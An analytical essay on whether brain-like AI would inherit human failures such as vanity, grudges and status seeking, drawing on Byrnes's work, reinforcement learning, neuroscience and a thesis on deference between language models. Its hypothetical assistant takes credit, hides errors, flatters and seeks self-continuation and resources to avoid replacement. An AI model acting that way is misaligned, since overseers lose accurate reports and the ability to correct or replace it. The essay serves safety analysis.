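# Would AI built like the human mind inherit human motivational failures?

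## What it means to imitate the human mind, and how a trait could be inherited

Brain-like AI uses the brain's principles of learning and motivation without copying any particular person's brain. Part of its appeal is that people have long lived with minds like their own, so they might find it easier to predict and correct a machine that learned and wanted things as they do. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what brain science could contribute to safe AI, makes this case but also points out that humans wage war, favour their own groups and reason with systematic biases. A naive copy of human neural architecture would reproduce these weaknesses along with the strengths.

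Engineers who want an office assistant to care what people think might give it something like the human wish to be admired. In people, this wish does a lot of good by helping to keep them honest, punctual and willing to practise. It also leads them to claim credit for other people's ideas, hide their mistakes and hold grudges against anyone who laughed at them. These are small examples of a motivational failure mode, a regular way in which an agent's drives lead it to harm others, believe falsehoods or defeat its own aims. Whether the assistant would also hold grudges depends on what the engineers copied and on what produces grudges in humans. The tendency might be part of the wish itself, or it might come from the way the assistant learns, the novels in its training data, or working in an office where a reputation for touchiness brings advantages.

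### Four things an engineer could copy

The most literal way to imitate the human mind is to copy the physical detail of a brain. A whole brain emulation would be a computer simulation of one person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Its builders would have to map the neurons and their connections, measure how the cells respond to one another, and reproduce all of this in software. If they succeeded, the emulation would inherit the person's traits, so the emulation of a vain man would be vain. If they nearly succeeded, the result would be worse, because, as Mineault and colleagues point out, a copy that gets some physical details wrong, or that receives different inputs from the original, may behave in ways nobody intended. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Neuroscientists have a full wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, but a wiring map alone does not show how each cell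 behaves.

Brain-like AI copies the brain's learning method and, where the designers choose to, its drives. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the fullest account in an online series he began in 2022. In the opening post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, he describes a program that uses algorithmic ingredients similar to the brain's and can do the intelligent things people do for the same underlying reasons. Such a program can do without simulated neurons and a good deal of the brain's anatomy. Some people born without a cerebellum live independently and hold jobs, and some highly intelligent people have never had a sense of smell, so a designer working quickly would leave both out. Byrnes compares this to the Wright brothers, who took close inspiration from soaring birds but omitted the flapping.

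No one has built a complete AI that imitates the human mind, but parts of one exist. Programs that learn by reward and plan with a learned model of the world already play games and control robots. Neuroscientists are still studying the parts of the mind that nobody yet understands. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) proposes a theory of learning in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. O'Reilly requires the theory to approximate a powerful general learning algorithm, run on circuits known to exist in the neocortex, and use mechanisms that can each be explained in detail.

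Cognitive architectures copy how the human mind organises memory and reasoning. Researchers have used two of them, ACT-R and Soar, for decades. In ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, separate modules hold facts, goals and perceptions, and a central set of if-then rules acts on them, one rule at a time. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, generates possible operations and selects among them. When it has no basis for selecting, it treats the choice as a separate problem and stores the solution as a new rule. Psychologists fit ACT-R to human response times and errors, and Soar has flown simulated aircraft in military exercises. In both, the goals come largely from whoever writes the model. Cognitive emulation, a more recent and closely related proposal, would have AI reason in steps that people can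 follow.

Language models are what most people now mean by "AI". A language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous amount of human text to predict what comes next, so it imitates what people write, not how their brains are built. Developers usually then train it by reward as well, a complication discussed below.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a computing system, and they help sort attempts to imitate the human mind. The computational level is the problem the system solves, such as adding numbers. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, such as adding the right-hand column and carrying the one. The implementation level is the physical material that carries out the procedure, such as gears or transistors. Whole brain emulation starts from the implementation level. Brain-like AI aims mainly at the algorithmic level,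 but the choice of drives belongs to the computational level because the drives determine what problem the learner is solving. Mineault and colleagues also put cognitive architectures at the computational level, which seems right for the Bayesian models they have in mind but less so for ACT-R and Soar, whose rules and memory stores amount to claims about procedure. Language models are hard to place because their training matches human behaviour without copying any level of the brain, unless one counts the task of producing what a person would write next.

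Copying the human mind at a higher level leaves out more of the original. This could be useful if it leaves out spite and vanity, but it may also omit something that restrained the original's behavior. Mineault and colleagues warn that it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety.

### How reward becomes wanting

To say precisely what it would mean to give a machine a wish, one needs the basics of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a score. An agent acts. After each action its reward function returns a number, high if what happened counts as good and low or negative if it counts as bad. Since the agent has to do well over time and not merely on the next move, it keeps an estimate, for each situation, of how much reward is likely to follow. That estimate is the situation's value. The gap between what the agent expected and what it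 got is the prediction error, written δ, and learning consists in closing the gap a little at a time:

V ← V + η·δ

Here V is the current value estimate, and the learning rate η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single experience moves that estimate. In the simplest case, where a reward r arrives and the episode ends, δ is r − V.

Suppose the office assistant's reward function returns 1 whenever somebody praises it, and let η be 0.2. V, the assistant's expected reward, starts at 0. The assistant shows its work to a colleague, who praises it, so δ is 1 and V rises to 0.2. The next time, the praise is partly expected, so δ is only 0.8 and V rises to 0.36. After ten rounds of praise, V is about 0.89. On the eleventh round the colleague says nothing, so the reward is 0, δ is −0.89, and V drops to 0.71. The error is negative even though nobody punished the assistant, because the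 reward was lower than the expected 0.89.

Value also spreads backwards in time. When one situation leads to another, the error includes the value of the next situation: δ = r + V(next) − V(now). (Textbooks usually shrink V(next) slightly so that distant rewards count for less.) Suppose an invitation to a meeting regularly comes before the praise. The invitation itself brings no reward, but it leads to a situation worth 0.89, so its value rises from 0 to about 0.18 on the first occasion and keeps rising after that. The assistant begins to seek invitations, although no engineer included them in the reward function.

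Many systems have an actor, which proposes what to do, and a critic, which holds the values and evaluates. The same prediction error trains both. When an outcome is better than the critic predicted, the critic raises its estimate and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the proposal. If the agent has also learned a model of how the world responds, it can plan by running a proposal through the model first and having the critic assess the simulated result. Byrnes sees substantial overlap between the safety problems of such systems and those of brain-like AI. The biological evidence for comparing these systems to the brain is respectable. Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, notes that some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely parallels the prediction error.

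The equation also shows why a learner without reward has no wishes. If r is always zero and every value starts at zero, δ is always zero. In a 2026 summary of the series, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes makes the point with MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and Atari games without being told the rules. If its reward function always returns zero, MuZero will make random moves indefinitely and won't develop a goal such as fighting for justice.

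### The learning and steering subsystems

The office assistant gets its reward function from engineers. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes traces the human reward function to a small part of the brain. More than 90 per cent of the brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, forms what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem. It learns from scratch, meaning that its output is no more useful to the animal than random output early in life and becomes useful only with experience. This differs from the old idea of the blank slate because the genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the rates of change, though not the content.

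The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. It is mostly hardwired and performs specific tasks, such as raising goosebumps when the animal is cold and making food rewarding when it is undernourished. In mice, a circuit that detects an expanding dark blob overhead (probably a bird) connects directly to a circuit for running away. The steering subsystem also sends reward signals to the learning subsystem, and the components of this reward function are the innate drives. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, a human brainstem might reward high social status while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn, so two broadly similar learners behave very differently. The example is meant to distinguish drives from goals. Getting out of debt, for instance, is a goal people acquire from a combination of their innate drives and what they have learned about money.

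The steering subsystem has no access to learned concepts, which raises a puzzle about the wish to be admired. Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work one admires. The shame comes in large part from the steering subsystem, yet no gene can contain the concept "important scientist" or specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Byrnes suggests that the solution is a set of circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal before it arrives. Connections that improve the prediction survive, and the rest weaken. For example, a child's steering subsystem might react badly, by instinct, to an angry adult voice. An assessor would learn to predict that reaction first from a frown, later from a broken vase, and after twenty years of further learning, from a distinguished visitor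 peering at an error on a slide.

Engineers would face the same puzzle. They cannot write "be admired" into a reward function, because the assistant's concept of admiration, once it has one, will be somewhere among a vast number of unlabelled parameters. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, another of Byrnes's posts, presents this as the central difficulty in giving a brain-like system any goal. Engineers can instead write a stand-in, such as a detector for smiles or a count of five-star ratings, and the assistant will learn to want whatever the stand-in measures. A "copied" drive may therefore only loosely resemble the human one, and its failures need not match human failures.

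All of this rests on a hypothesis. Byrnes argues that the cortex learns from scratch, citing signs that the lower brain runs most newborn behaviour and the similar structure of cortical areas that do very different jobs. The cerebellum provides another argument, because its 50 billion tiny granule cells appear to connect with their neighbours partly at random. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each link, and a system with random connections has to learn before it can do anything useful. Marblestone adds a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where one would expect a large stock of built-in instincts. When young songbirds practise, their dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches their memory of a tutor's song, so a reward signal can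 depend on learned material.

The critics include most evolutionary psychologists, who hold that the cortex contains specialised evolved modules, and researchers who think evolution "pretrains" the cortex so that it has useful behaviour from the start. If edges and faces have always been part of the world, an animal born with some knowledge of them would have a head start. The data on infants are also hard to interpret. Byrnes notes that two respected books report newborns imitating an adult who sticks out a tongue, while other researchers think babies do this in response to anything interesting, including flashing lights. Byrnes's own confidence comes mostly from years of finding satisfying explanations within the framework. This is weaker support than a decisive experiment, because a resourceful theorist can do the same within many frameworks. Marblestone, a sympathetic reader, calls the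 theory far from validated in its details. The theory also resembles the discredited "triune brain", in which a rational new brain sits on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes acknowledges the likeness but rejects the evolutionary story that discredited the older theory, and holds that even the earliest vertebrates had both a simple learner and a simple steering system.

In an artificial system, the separation is built in, because a programmer writes the reward function in one place and the learning algorithm in another. The dispute matters for anyone who copies the brain closely. If the cortex starts out empty of content, an engineer can copy its learning method without copying human motives. If the critics are right, the cortex may already contain some human motives, and the engineer will copy them without noticing.

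### Four routes of inheritance

A machine can inherit a human trait through a copied drive. Engineers put a counterpart of an innate human drive into the reward function, and it produces the same behaviour in the machine as the original does in people. The assistant with its reward for praise is an example. Byrnes suggests that the human drive in this case is Approval Reward, an innate drive that makes people find it rewarding when those they like or admire think well of them.

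Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem by whether intelligence needs them. Curiosity is probably necessary, at least early in training. Some drive to attend to people and language may be too, because a learner with undirected curiosity might study the shapes of clouds indefinitely. The social instincts, hunger, disgust and the fear of spiders seem unnecessary. As evidence, Byrnes notes that high-functioning sociopaths, autistic people and people with schizophrenia differ widely in their social drives, yet all have general intelligence. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because all of these people have some social drives and grew up among others who had the usual set. Still, it agrees with Nick Bostrom's more abstract orthogonality thesis, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises as the claim that essentially any level of intelligence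 is compatible with any type of goal. Engineers can also invent drives that no animal has ever had, such as one for raising a bank balance. Byrnes expects the first brain-like systems to have motives quite unlike ours, because curiosity and a custom-made reward are easier to program than compassion. If so, the assistant's vanity would appear only if somebody had made the effort to program it.

A trait can also arise as a by-product of the learning method. In the example of the colleague who stopped giving praise, the assistant's estimate has fallen only from 0.89 to 0.46 after three silent rounds. For some time it will keep seeking out a person who no longer has anything to offer, much as people keep checking for messages from someone who has stopped writing. This persistence comes from the small learning rate, not from a drive for lingering attachment. Engineers could reduce it by raising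 η, but each adjustment has a drawback. With η at 1, for example, the assistant would give up on a loyal colleague after one distracted morning. Cognitive architectures have by-products too. ACT-R retrieves a memory more readily the more recently and frequently it has been used, so an assistant built that way would tend to recall last week's snub before last year's kindness.

AI could also inherit traits from human training data, even if it did not resemble the brain at all. A language model trains on quarrels, memoirs, revenge tragedies and office email. Insults often precede wounded replies in that text, so when someone insults the model, a wounded reply is among the likelier continuations. Byrnes stresses how odd this process is by biological standards. A person who watches someone sulk learns from it and may or may not choose to sulk too, whereas a language model in its first stage of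 training turns observed behaviour directly into its own behaviour.

Finally, an AI's situation may reward the trait however the AI is designed. Everitt and colleagues list aims that serve almost any final goal. An agent that wants to cure a disease or count the digits of π will do better if it continues to exist, keeps its goals intact and acquires resources. These aims can look like a survival instinct or greed. Admiration is also useful for almost any goal wherever reputation brings advantages. An assistant that cares only about filing, but will be replaced if its ratings slip, has a reason to seek approval, take credit and keep quiet about errors. There are exceptions, especially where other agents respond to what they know of an agent's goals. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then deal with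 it more readily.

The route matters because it determines what would remove the trait. A designer can leave out a copied drive. A by-product of learning will come back in any system that learns the same way, even if its designers never considered human psychology, so they would have to change the learning rule or compensate for it. If the trait comes from human text, engineers can filter the text or train against the behaviour afterwards, but deleting a line from the reward function will do nothing. If it comes from the situation, the machine may not need to change, since the trait should fade once the office stops tying the assistant's survival to its ratings. An experimenter can test these explanations by changing one of these things, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the vanity goes away.

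In most real systems, a trait could have several sources. A whole brain emulation would copy a person's drives and learning method together, along with everything the person had learned through them. Language models first pick up traits from text, and then developers train many of them on people's ratings of their answers. This second stage rewards answers that people approve of, so it may have some of the effects of a circuit in the hypothalamus, even though it doesn't copy one. A flattering answer from such a model could come partly from the text, partly from the ratings and partly from the general usefulness of pleasing customers.

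### Would anyone program resentment?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI safety, has long argued that nothing like the assistant's grudge would appear unless somebody put it there. In a 1999 mailing list message, *Does a parental model work for having A.I. that can be trusted?*, Yudkowsky wrote that AIs cannot feel resentment or gratitude because "they're not wired for it". Yudkowsky expanded the argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which imagines someone punching an AI on the nose. In a human, adrenaline surges and the hands form fists before any thought occurs. A young AI would register the blow and might conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. To arrive at hitting back, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that it and the attacker were opponents, as in chess, and that people throw fewer punches at those who punch back. Humans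 need none of this reasoning because evolution built the response into them, and an adaptation with so many intricate parts would not appear in source code by accident.

Yudkowsky later applied the point to status. He argued that an AI would notice its low rank, form a lasting hatred of its programmers and plot against them only if the programmers wrote that reaction in, and it is hard to see why they would. He compared this to biology, where an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a sensor for cold and a link between the sensor and the coat. Similarly, a disposition to turn bitter when slighted and kind when well treated takes more machinery than plain kindness does. People overlook the machinery because every human has it, while treatment varies from child to child and so seems to be the only cause. Yudkowsky claims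 that the causes of a program's behavior lead back to something its makers set up, even when they did not foresee the behavior. *Ghosts in the Machine* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which made better moves than anyone could have written into it.

This is persuasive as an argument about copied drives. If the engineers leave out the reward for praise and everything like it, the machine will not develop a human sense of rank on its own. It also means that a kind upbringing alone would not make the machine kind, since a good upbringing works on children through responses that the machine would lack.

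The argument from complexity works only against traits that need a lot of machinery, and a by-product of a one-line learning rule needs almost none. It is unclear how many traits could arise this way. The assistant whose colleague fell silent had a negative prediction error, which is a fair model of disappointment. To feel resentment, the assistant would also have to blame a particular person and want that person to suffer, and nothing in V ← V + η·δ produces either. Yudkowsky may well be right that an AI would not inherit resentment by this route.

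Training data is a stronger objection to the argument. A language model can produce a sullen reply on the right occasions, though no one programmed it to, because its training text contains a huge number of slights and people's responses to them. Yudkowsky thought the conditional machinery behind such responses was too elaborate to arise by chance, but training builds an imitation of it from these examples. He came close to this point in 2001. A footnote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* allows that a fairly stupid AI might get the idea of punching back from its memories of human literature, and adds that it might equally well try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of no longer loving it. Yudkowsky presented this as a quirk of a badly made AI, but it is now a fair description of a risk in the way AI is usually made.

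Yudkowsky recognized that some situations could reward retaliation in an AI, but denied that this would amount to the human trait. An AI might retaliate because doing so served its other goals, but it would then be following a subgoal and would feel no need to strike back. He also argued that it would have little reason to turn the subgoal into an instinct, since a fast computer saves almost no time by skipping the reasoning, and the AI would lose the ability to hold back when retaliating would be a mistake. Retaliation harms its target either way, but the distinction affects how long it lasts, because an agent with a grudge continues after retaliation has stopped serving its other goals, while one following a subgoal stops.

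## Status seeking

As with revenge, it matters whether an agent wants rank for its own sake or only as a means to something else. People like others to look up to them, often even when they have nothing further to gain. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. Because status depends on how able someone seems, an incompetent person who looks confident can have high status. A person's status also varies from group to group. Being a good sprinter earns an engineer little status among colleagues, because it doesn't help the team, and the head of a department may have little status at home.

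### Prestige and dominance

Psychologists often call this kind of status "prestige" and distinguish it from dominance, which is deference won by threat. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes gives the example of a teenager who meets a favourite pop singer. If the singer suggests a certain bar, the fan wants to go there because the singer's liking for it makes it attractive. The fan isn't afraid and doesn't expect a favour. Where one person dominates another, both want to decide, and one gives way for fear of the other's anger, as when an employee obeys a hated boss to keep a job. Dominance doesn't require violence. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, a study of status seeking, counts trying to shame an ideological opponent as seeking dominance.

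Researchers disagree about how much dominance matters in humans. Zeng and colleagues report in *Dominance in humans* that some researchers think coercion plays little or no part in human rank, unlike rank among the other great apes. Anderson and colleagues leave dominance out of their review because few scholars have proposed that people have a basic need to influence others through fear. Byrnes thinks people may well have a drive to feel feared, separate from the drive to feel admired. An AI assistant that wanted to be admired would have a reason to be useful, or at least to look useful, while one that wanted to be feared would have a reason to acquire some means of hurting people.

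### Is the desire for status fundamental?

Anderson and colleagues set four tests for whether a motive is fundamental. Satisfying it must affect people's long-term well-being and health. It must drive many kinds of behaviour in many settings. It must not derive from another motive, as the wish for ice cream derives from hunger. It must also appear in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, though it can be stronger in some than in others.

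In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status were happier. On average, someone one standard deviation higher in status was 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. Researchers who followed business students into their first jobs found that the students' well-being rose and fell with their status. In an experiment, people imagined talking to someone of very high or very low status, which shifted their sense of their own status. Those who came away feeling higher in status reported greater well-being. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted people's long-term positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need measured.

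Status and belonging often go together, but a person can have one without the other, like a friend whom everyone likes but nobody asks for advice. *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, a 2025 study of people with narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic traits, therefore measures the wish for respect separately from the wish for acceptance. Some psychologists think that people want status only because they want to belong, but Anderson and colleagues report that status still predicted well-being after researchers allowed for how accepted and liked people felt. They also report that the imagined conversations changed well-being without changing how accepted people felt.

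This makes a good case that status matters to nearly everyone, but a motive can be fundamental in this sense without being innate. Anderson and colleagues themselves give a reason, independent of evolution, to expect people to seek status. Status differences seem to emerge wherever people gather, and those at the top get more attention, influence and access to scarce resources, so anyone living among people would have reason to pursue status. Allowing for belonging doesn't rule this out, because people who had merely learned that respect brings help would also be happier with more of it. The 123-country survey is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it measured respect partly by asking whether people felt proud of something, which is close to asking whether they felt good.

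An innate drive and a learned strategy can produce the same behaviour. In Byrnes's examples, people avoid playing with loaded guns because they have learned what guns do, large harmless spiders because of an inborn fear, and cliff edges for both kinds of reason. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives several reasons for thinking the wish for admiration is innate. Children want it from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing. Adults would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do far more for them. The wish seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies widely, and some psychopaths seem to lack it almost entirely. Innate traits such as sensitivity to pain and hunger vary in a similar way, whereas nearly everyone learns a useful strategy such as scratching an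 itch with their fingernails.

These arguments are reasonable, but a determined sceptic could answer most of them. Small children depend on adults for everything, so they have many chances to learn that approval brings benefits. They might later value the approval of film stars out of habit.

### Rank and approval in the brain

Brain imaging provides indirect evidence that the human brain processes social approval and money in similar ways. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people in two experiments on separate days. In one, the participants gambled for money. In the other, they read what they believed were other people's impressions of their character. Good impressions strongly activated the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to reward, and the active areas overlapped with those that responded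 to money. This overlap doesn't show that the same cells respond to both, because each point in the image covers a huge number of neurons. Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, reanalysed the data from the same 19 people and found that the fine-grained patterns of activity were also similar in parts of the striatum. This makes a shared neural code more likely, but the scans still don't measure individual neurons.

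Zink and colleagues (2008), in *Know your place*, studied rank directly. They gave 72 volunteers skill ranks in a computer game and showed them opponents who supposedly ranked above or below them. The opponents were actually computers, and the experimenters rigged the results. Seeing a superior player engaged brain regions involved in attention and deliberate thought, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. When ranks could change, a result that might raise a player's status increased activity in regions that control the intention to act, while signs of a possible fall activated regions associated with emotional pain and frustration. Saxe and Haushofer (2008), in *For Love or Money*, a commentary on both studies, interpreted the findings as showing that money, praise and status share a common reward signal.

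The US National Institute of Mental Health, where Zink worked, titled its press release *Human brain appears hard wired for hierarchy*. The experiment cannot show this, because the volunteers were adults who had spent their lives in schools, families and workplaces with ranks, and a scan of an adult doesn't separate the effects of genes from those of experience. The striatum also responds to winning money, which nobody is born wanting, so a response there doesn't show that something is innately rewarding. Reinforcement learning would lead us to expect such responses to learned rewards. The office assistant's invitations to meetings had only a learned value, but an unexpected invitation would still produce a positive prediction error, just as unexpected praise would.

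Other studies add detail but do not resolve this difficulty. *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* describes an experiment in which pairs of people did the same paid estimation task in adjacent scanners. The ventral striatum's response to a person's own pay depended on what the other person received. *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* reports that people whose reward regions responded more to their own gains in reputation than to other people's also used social media more. *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a 2013 review, notes that a good reputation did not raise striatal activity in people diagnosed with autism. This could mean that an innate circuit works differently in them, or that they have learned to value other things through different social experience.

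Mason, Magee and Fiske (2014), in *Neural substrates of social status inference*, found that judging who had higher status engaged regions that people use to infer what others are thinking, which suggests that the brain has to infer status too. The observers seemed to be judging whose goals set the terms of the interaction. If so, status differs from a loud noise or a sweet taste, which the brainstem could detect by itself.

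Researchers have tested cause and effect by intervening in the brains of mice. Wang and colleagues (2011) ranked mice with the tube test, in which two animals enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and one forces the other to back out. High-ranking mice had stronger excitatory connections in the medial prefrontal cortex. When the researchers used viruses to strengthen or weaken these connections, the mice rose or fell in rank. Zhou and colleagues (2017), from the same laboratory, showed that activating the region with light made a mouse start winning immediately. Neurons there were most active while the mouse was pushing or resisting.

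These experiments establish a cause, which imaging cannot do. But pushing another mouse out of a tube is an act of dominance and has little to do with admiration. The treated mice may just have tried harder, without wanting rank any more than before. An animal that persists in every contest will end up near the top whether or not it cares about rank. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review of this work, notes that scientists have described animal hierarchies for a century but have only recently begun to study how the brain produces them.

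### How Approval Reward might work

Byrnes's account begins with the puzzle of the admired scientist. A hardwired circuit produces the shame, but the concepts that trigger it are learned and have no labels by which the circuit could identify them. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. The brain would need some signal of when it is right to learn the connection, so appealing to learning doesn't solve the problem.

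*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a 2024 post that Byrnes revised as a preprint in 2026, proposes a solution. For example, a manager might look up from an employee's report and smile.

The process starts in the brainstem, which has crude detectors for faces, voices and the way people walk. Byrnes thinks it also has one for eye contact. When one of these detectors responds, it turns the employee's attention to the manager and switches on a signal that means, roughly, "thinking about another person".

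One of the employee's Thought Assessors has learned from the employee's own feelings to signal pleasure whenever the concept of being pleased is active. For a fraction of a second after the manager looks up, the employee stops attending to their own bodily state, so any concept of a feeling that is active then will concern the manager, who looks pleased. The Thought Assessor still signals pleasure, because "the manager is pleased" and "I am pleased" share the concept of being pleased.

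The hardwired circuit knows nothing about managers or reports, but it can now combine two signals that it was built to read. One indicates a person and the other indicates pleasure, so together they indicate that someone else is pleased. The circuit turns this into reward. Its size depends on how important the encounter feels, which the circuit gets from the employee's level of physiological arousal, and its sign depends on whether the employee regards the other person as a friend or an enemy. A simplified version is:

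r = f × a × p

Here p is the other person's apparent pleasure (negative for displeasure), a is arousal, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Suppose the manager and a neighbour are both friends (f = 1) and seem equally pleased (p = 0.5). If arousal is 0.8 with the manager and 0.2 with the neighbour, the product is 0.4 for the manager's smile and 0.1 for the neighbour's. For a hated rival, f would be −1, so the rival's happiness would feel bad. The numbers are illustrative, and Byrnes doesn't think the relation is a simple product, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

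The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning. The employee comes to value whatever leads to the manager's smile, as the assistant came to value invitations.

The circuit described so far explains why people would want their friends to be happy. Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward, a proposed innate drive that makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's suffering unpleasant. People who make eye contact, turn around or say hello are usually thinking about the person in front of them. If the circuit responds most strongly at such moments, it will mostly reward other people's pleasure at the thought of oneself. Approval Reward, the drive to be admired, therefore needs no circuit of its own. Byrnes uses the same idea to explain why some people want admiration much more than they feel compassion. Someone who barely notices a stranger across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would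 get most of their social reward from being the object of attention. Byrnes suggests the reverse for many autistic people, because they may find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it.

Byrnes argues that status itself could not be an innate goal because it is too abstract for genes to specify. Genes can produce a cruder drive, which rewards people when someone else seems to feel good while thinking about them. This drive usually leads people towards status, but a digital companion that constantly praised its user might satisfy it without raising the user's standing with anybody.

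The same drive would also lead people to seek credit and avoid blame, because a friend's gratitude feels good and a friend's annoyance feels bad. This can make them helpful, but it can also lead them to hide problems, soften bad news and flatter. They would follow the norms of people they admire, which is why a 13-year-old copies the habits of 17-year-olds and ignores those of 40-year-olds. Since the predictors respond to thoughts as well as events, people could get a small reward just by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, and that the resulting feeling is pride.

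Norm enforcement is harder to explain. If nobody yet punished people for dressing badly, a person would have no reason to expect approval for punishing them, and the practice would never begin. Byrnes suggests that people first get angry with others for ordinary reasons, as when someone misses out on pizza because a sister wants sushi. Everyone then learns that anger at a behaviour is a sign of disliking it. A person can then impress an admired friend by getting angry about things the friend dislikes. This is plausible, but it depends on a mechanism for turning friends into enemies that Byrnes hasn't worked out.

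People also compete for prestige on internet forums, where they can't see each other's faces. This seems hard to explain if the drive starts with eye contact. Byrnes replies that the drive needs real encounters to develop, but that the predictors later respond to anything with a similar meaning. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any flattering situation could count as similar. Nobody has identified the neurons for friend and enemy or the signal for thinking about another person. Byrnes is very confident of the general division between learned and hardwired systems, but calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best".

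### Do hidden status motives explain more?

Other writers think status explains far more of human behaviour. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue that people go to school, give to charity and argue about politics largely to impress others, while believing they have nobler reasons. One of their better examples is conversation, where people compete to speak. If people talked mainly to exchange information, they would be eager to listen and would keep track of who owed them information. Competing to speak makes more sense if speaking is a way to show off what they know. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, suspects that even a disagreeable person devoted to the truth chooses which truths to pursue by unconsciously calculating the status each would bring.

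There is some evidence that people would benefit from hiding a desire for status. *Be careful what you wish for*, a 2024 study, found that people give less status to those who seem to want it. Simler and Hanson claim that people also strategically hide this desire from themselves, but Byrnes rejects this claim.

Byrnes accepts that people seek status, but he thinks status seeking, pride and blame avoidance all result from Approval Reward, and that none of them is secretly a means to another. His theory differs from Simler and Hanson's when pride and future status conflict. People sometimes stand up for a principle even though they expect everyone they know to despise them for it. On Byrnes's account, they may be imagining the approval of a dead grandparent or a film character, which is rewarding even though it will never improve their position. Simler and Hanson could answer that a reputation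 for integrity raises status in the long run. But they could say this about nearly any sacrifice, so it is hard to see what behaviour would count against their theory.

The disagreement affects whether engineers could copy human curiosity without also copying status seeking. If Byrnes is right, they could, because the two have different sources. If Wei Dai is right, human curiosity may depend on status for its direction, and a machine that didn't care about status would need another way to choose which questions to work on. Byrnes answers that the machine could have long-term goals and also enjoy working things out. Nobody has built such a machine to test whether that would be enough.

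### Rank among artificial agents

No one has yet given an artificial agent a complete human-like circuit for approval, so existing experiments study ways an AI might come to seek status without a drive copied from humans.

The most direct test of the effect of human training data is *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University. It adapts a 1972 experiment in which people deferred to partners of higher status even when that status was irrelevant to the task. In Barkett's version, two language models separately rated how positive a film review was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then received information about its partner, along with both ratings, and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. The results cover about 500 trials in each of six conditions, although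 the methods section lists 50 per condition.

Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, deferred to each other at nearly the same rate when they had equal status. When Barkett called one a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee, the junior deferred in 59 per cent of trials and the senior in 24 per cent. Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Pairing and assigned status | GPT-4.1-nano defers | Partner defers |
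|---|---|---|
| Two copies, equal status | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Two copies, partner junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| With GPT-3.5-turbo, no status given | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| With GPT-3.5-turbo, equal status | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| With GPT-3.5-turbo, partner junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| With GPT-3.5-turbo, partner senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

The figures don't support Barkett's conclusions very well that differences in ability matter more than assigned status and that the models have some implicit sense of which is more capable. If ability drove deference, GPT-4.1-nano should have deferred less to a weaker partner than to a copy of itself. Instead, its rate rose from 42.5 to 75.7 per cent, almost the same as its partner's. A simpler explanation is that two copies of a model often give the same rating, which leaves no disagreement in which to defer. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74 to 78 per cent of trials whatever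 its status, so it may have ignored its role, while GPT-4.1-nano followed the instruction to stand firm.

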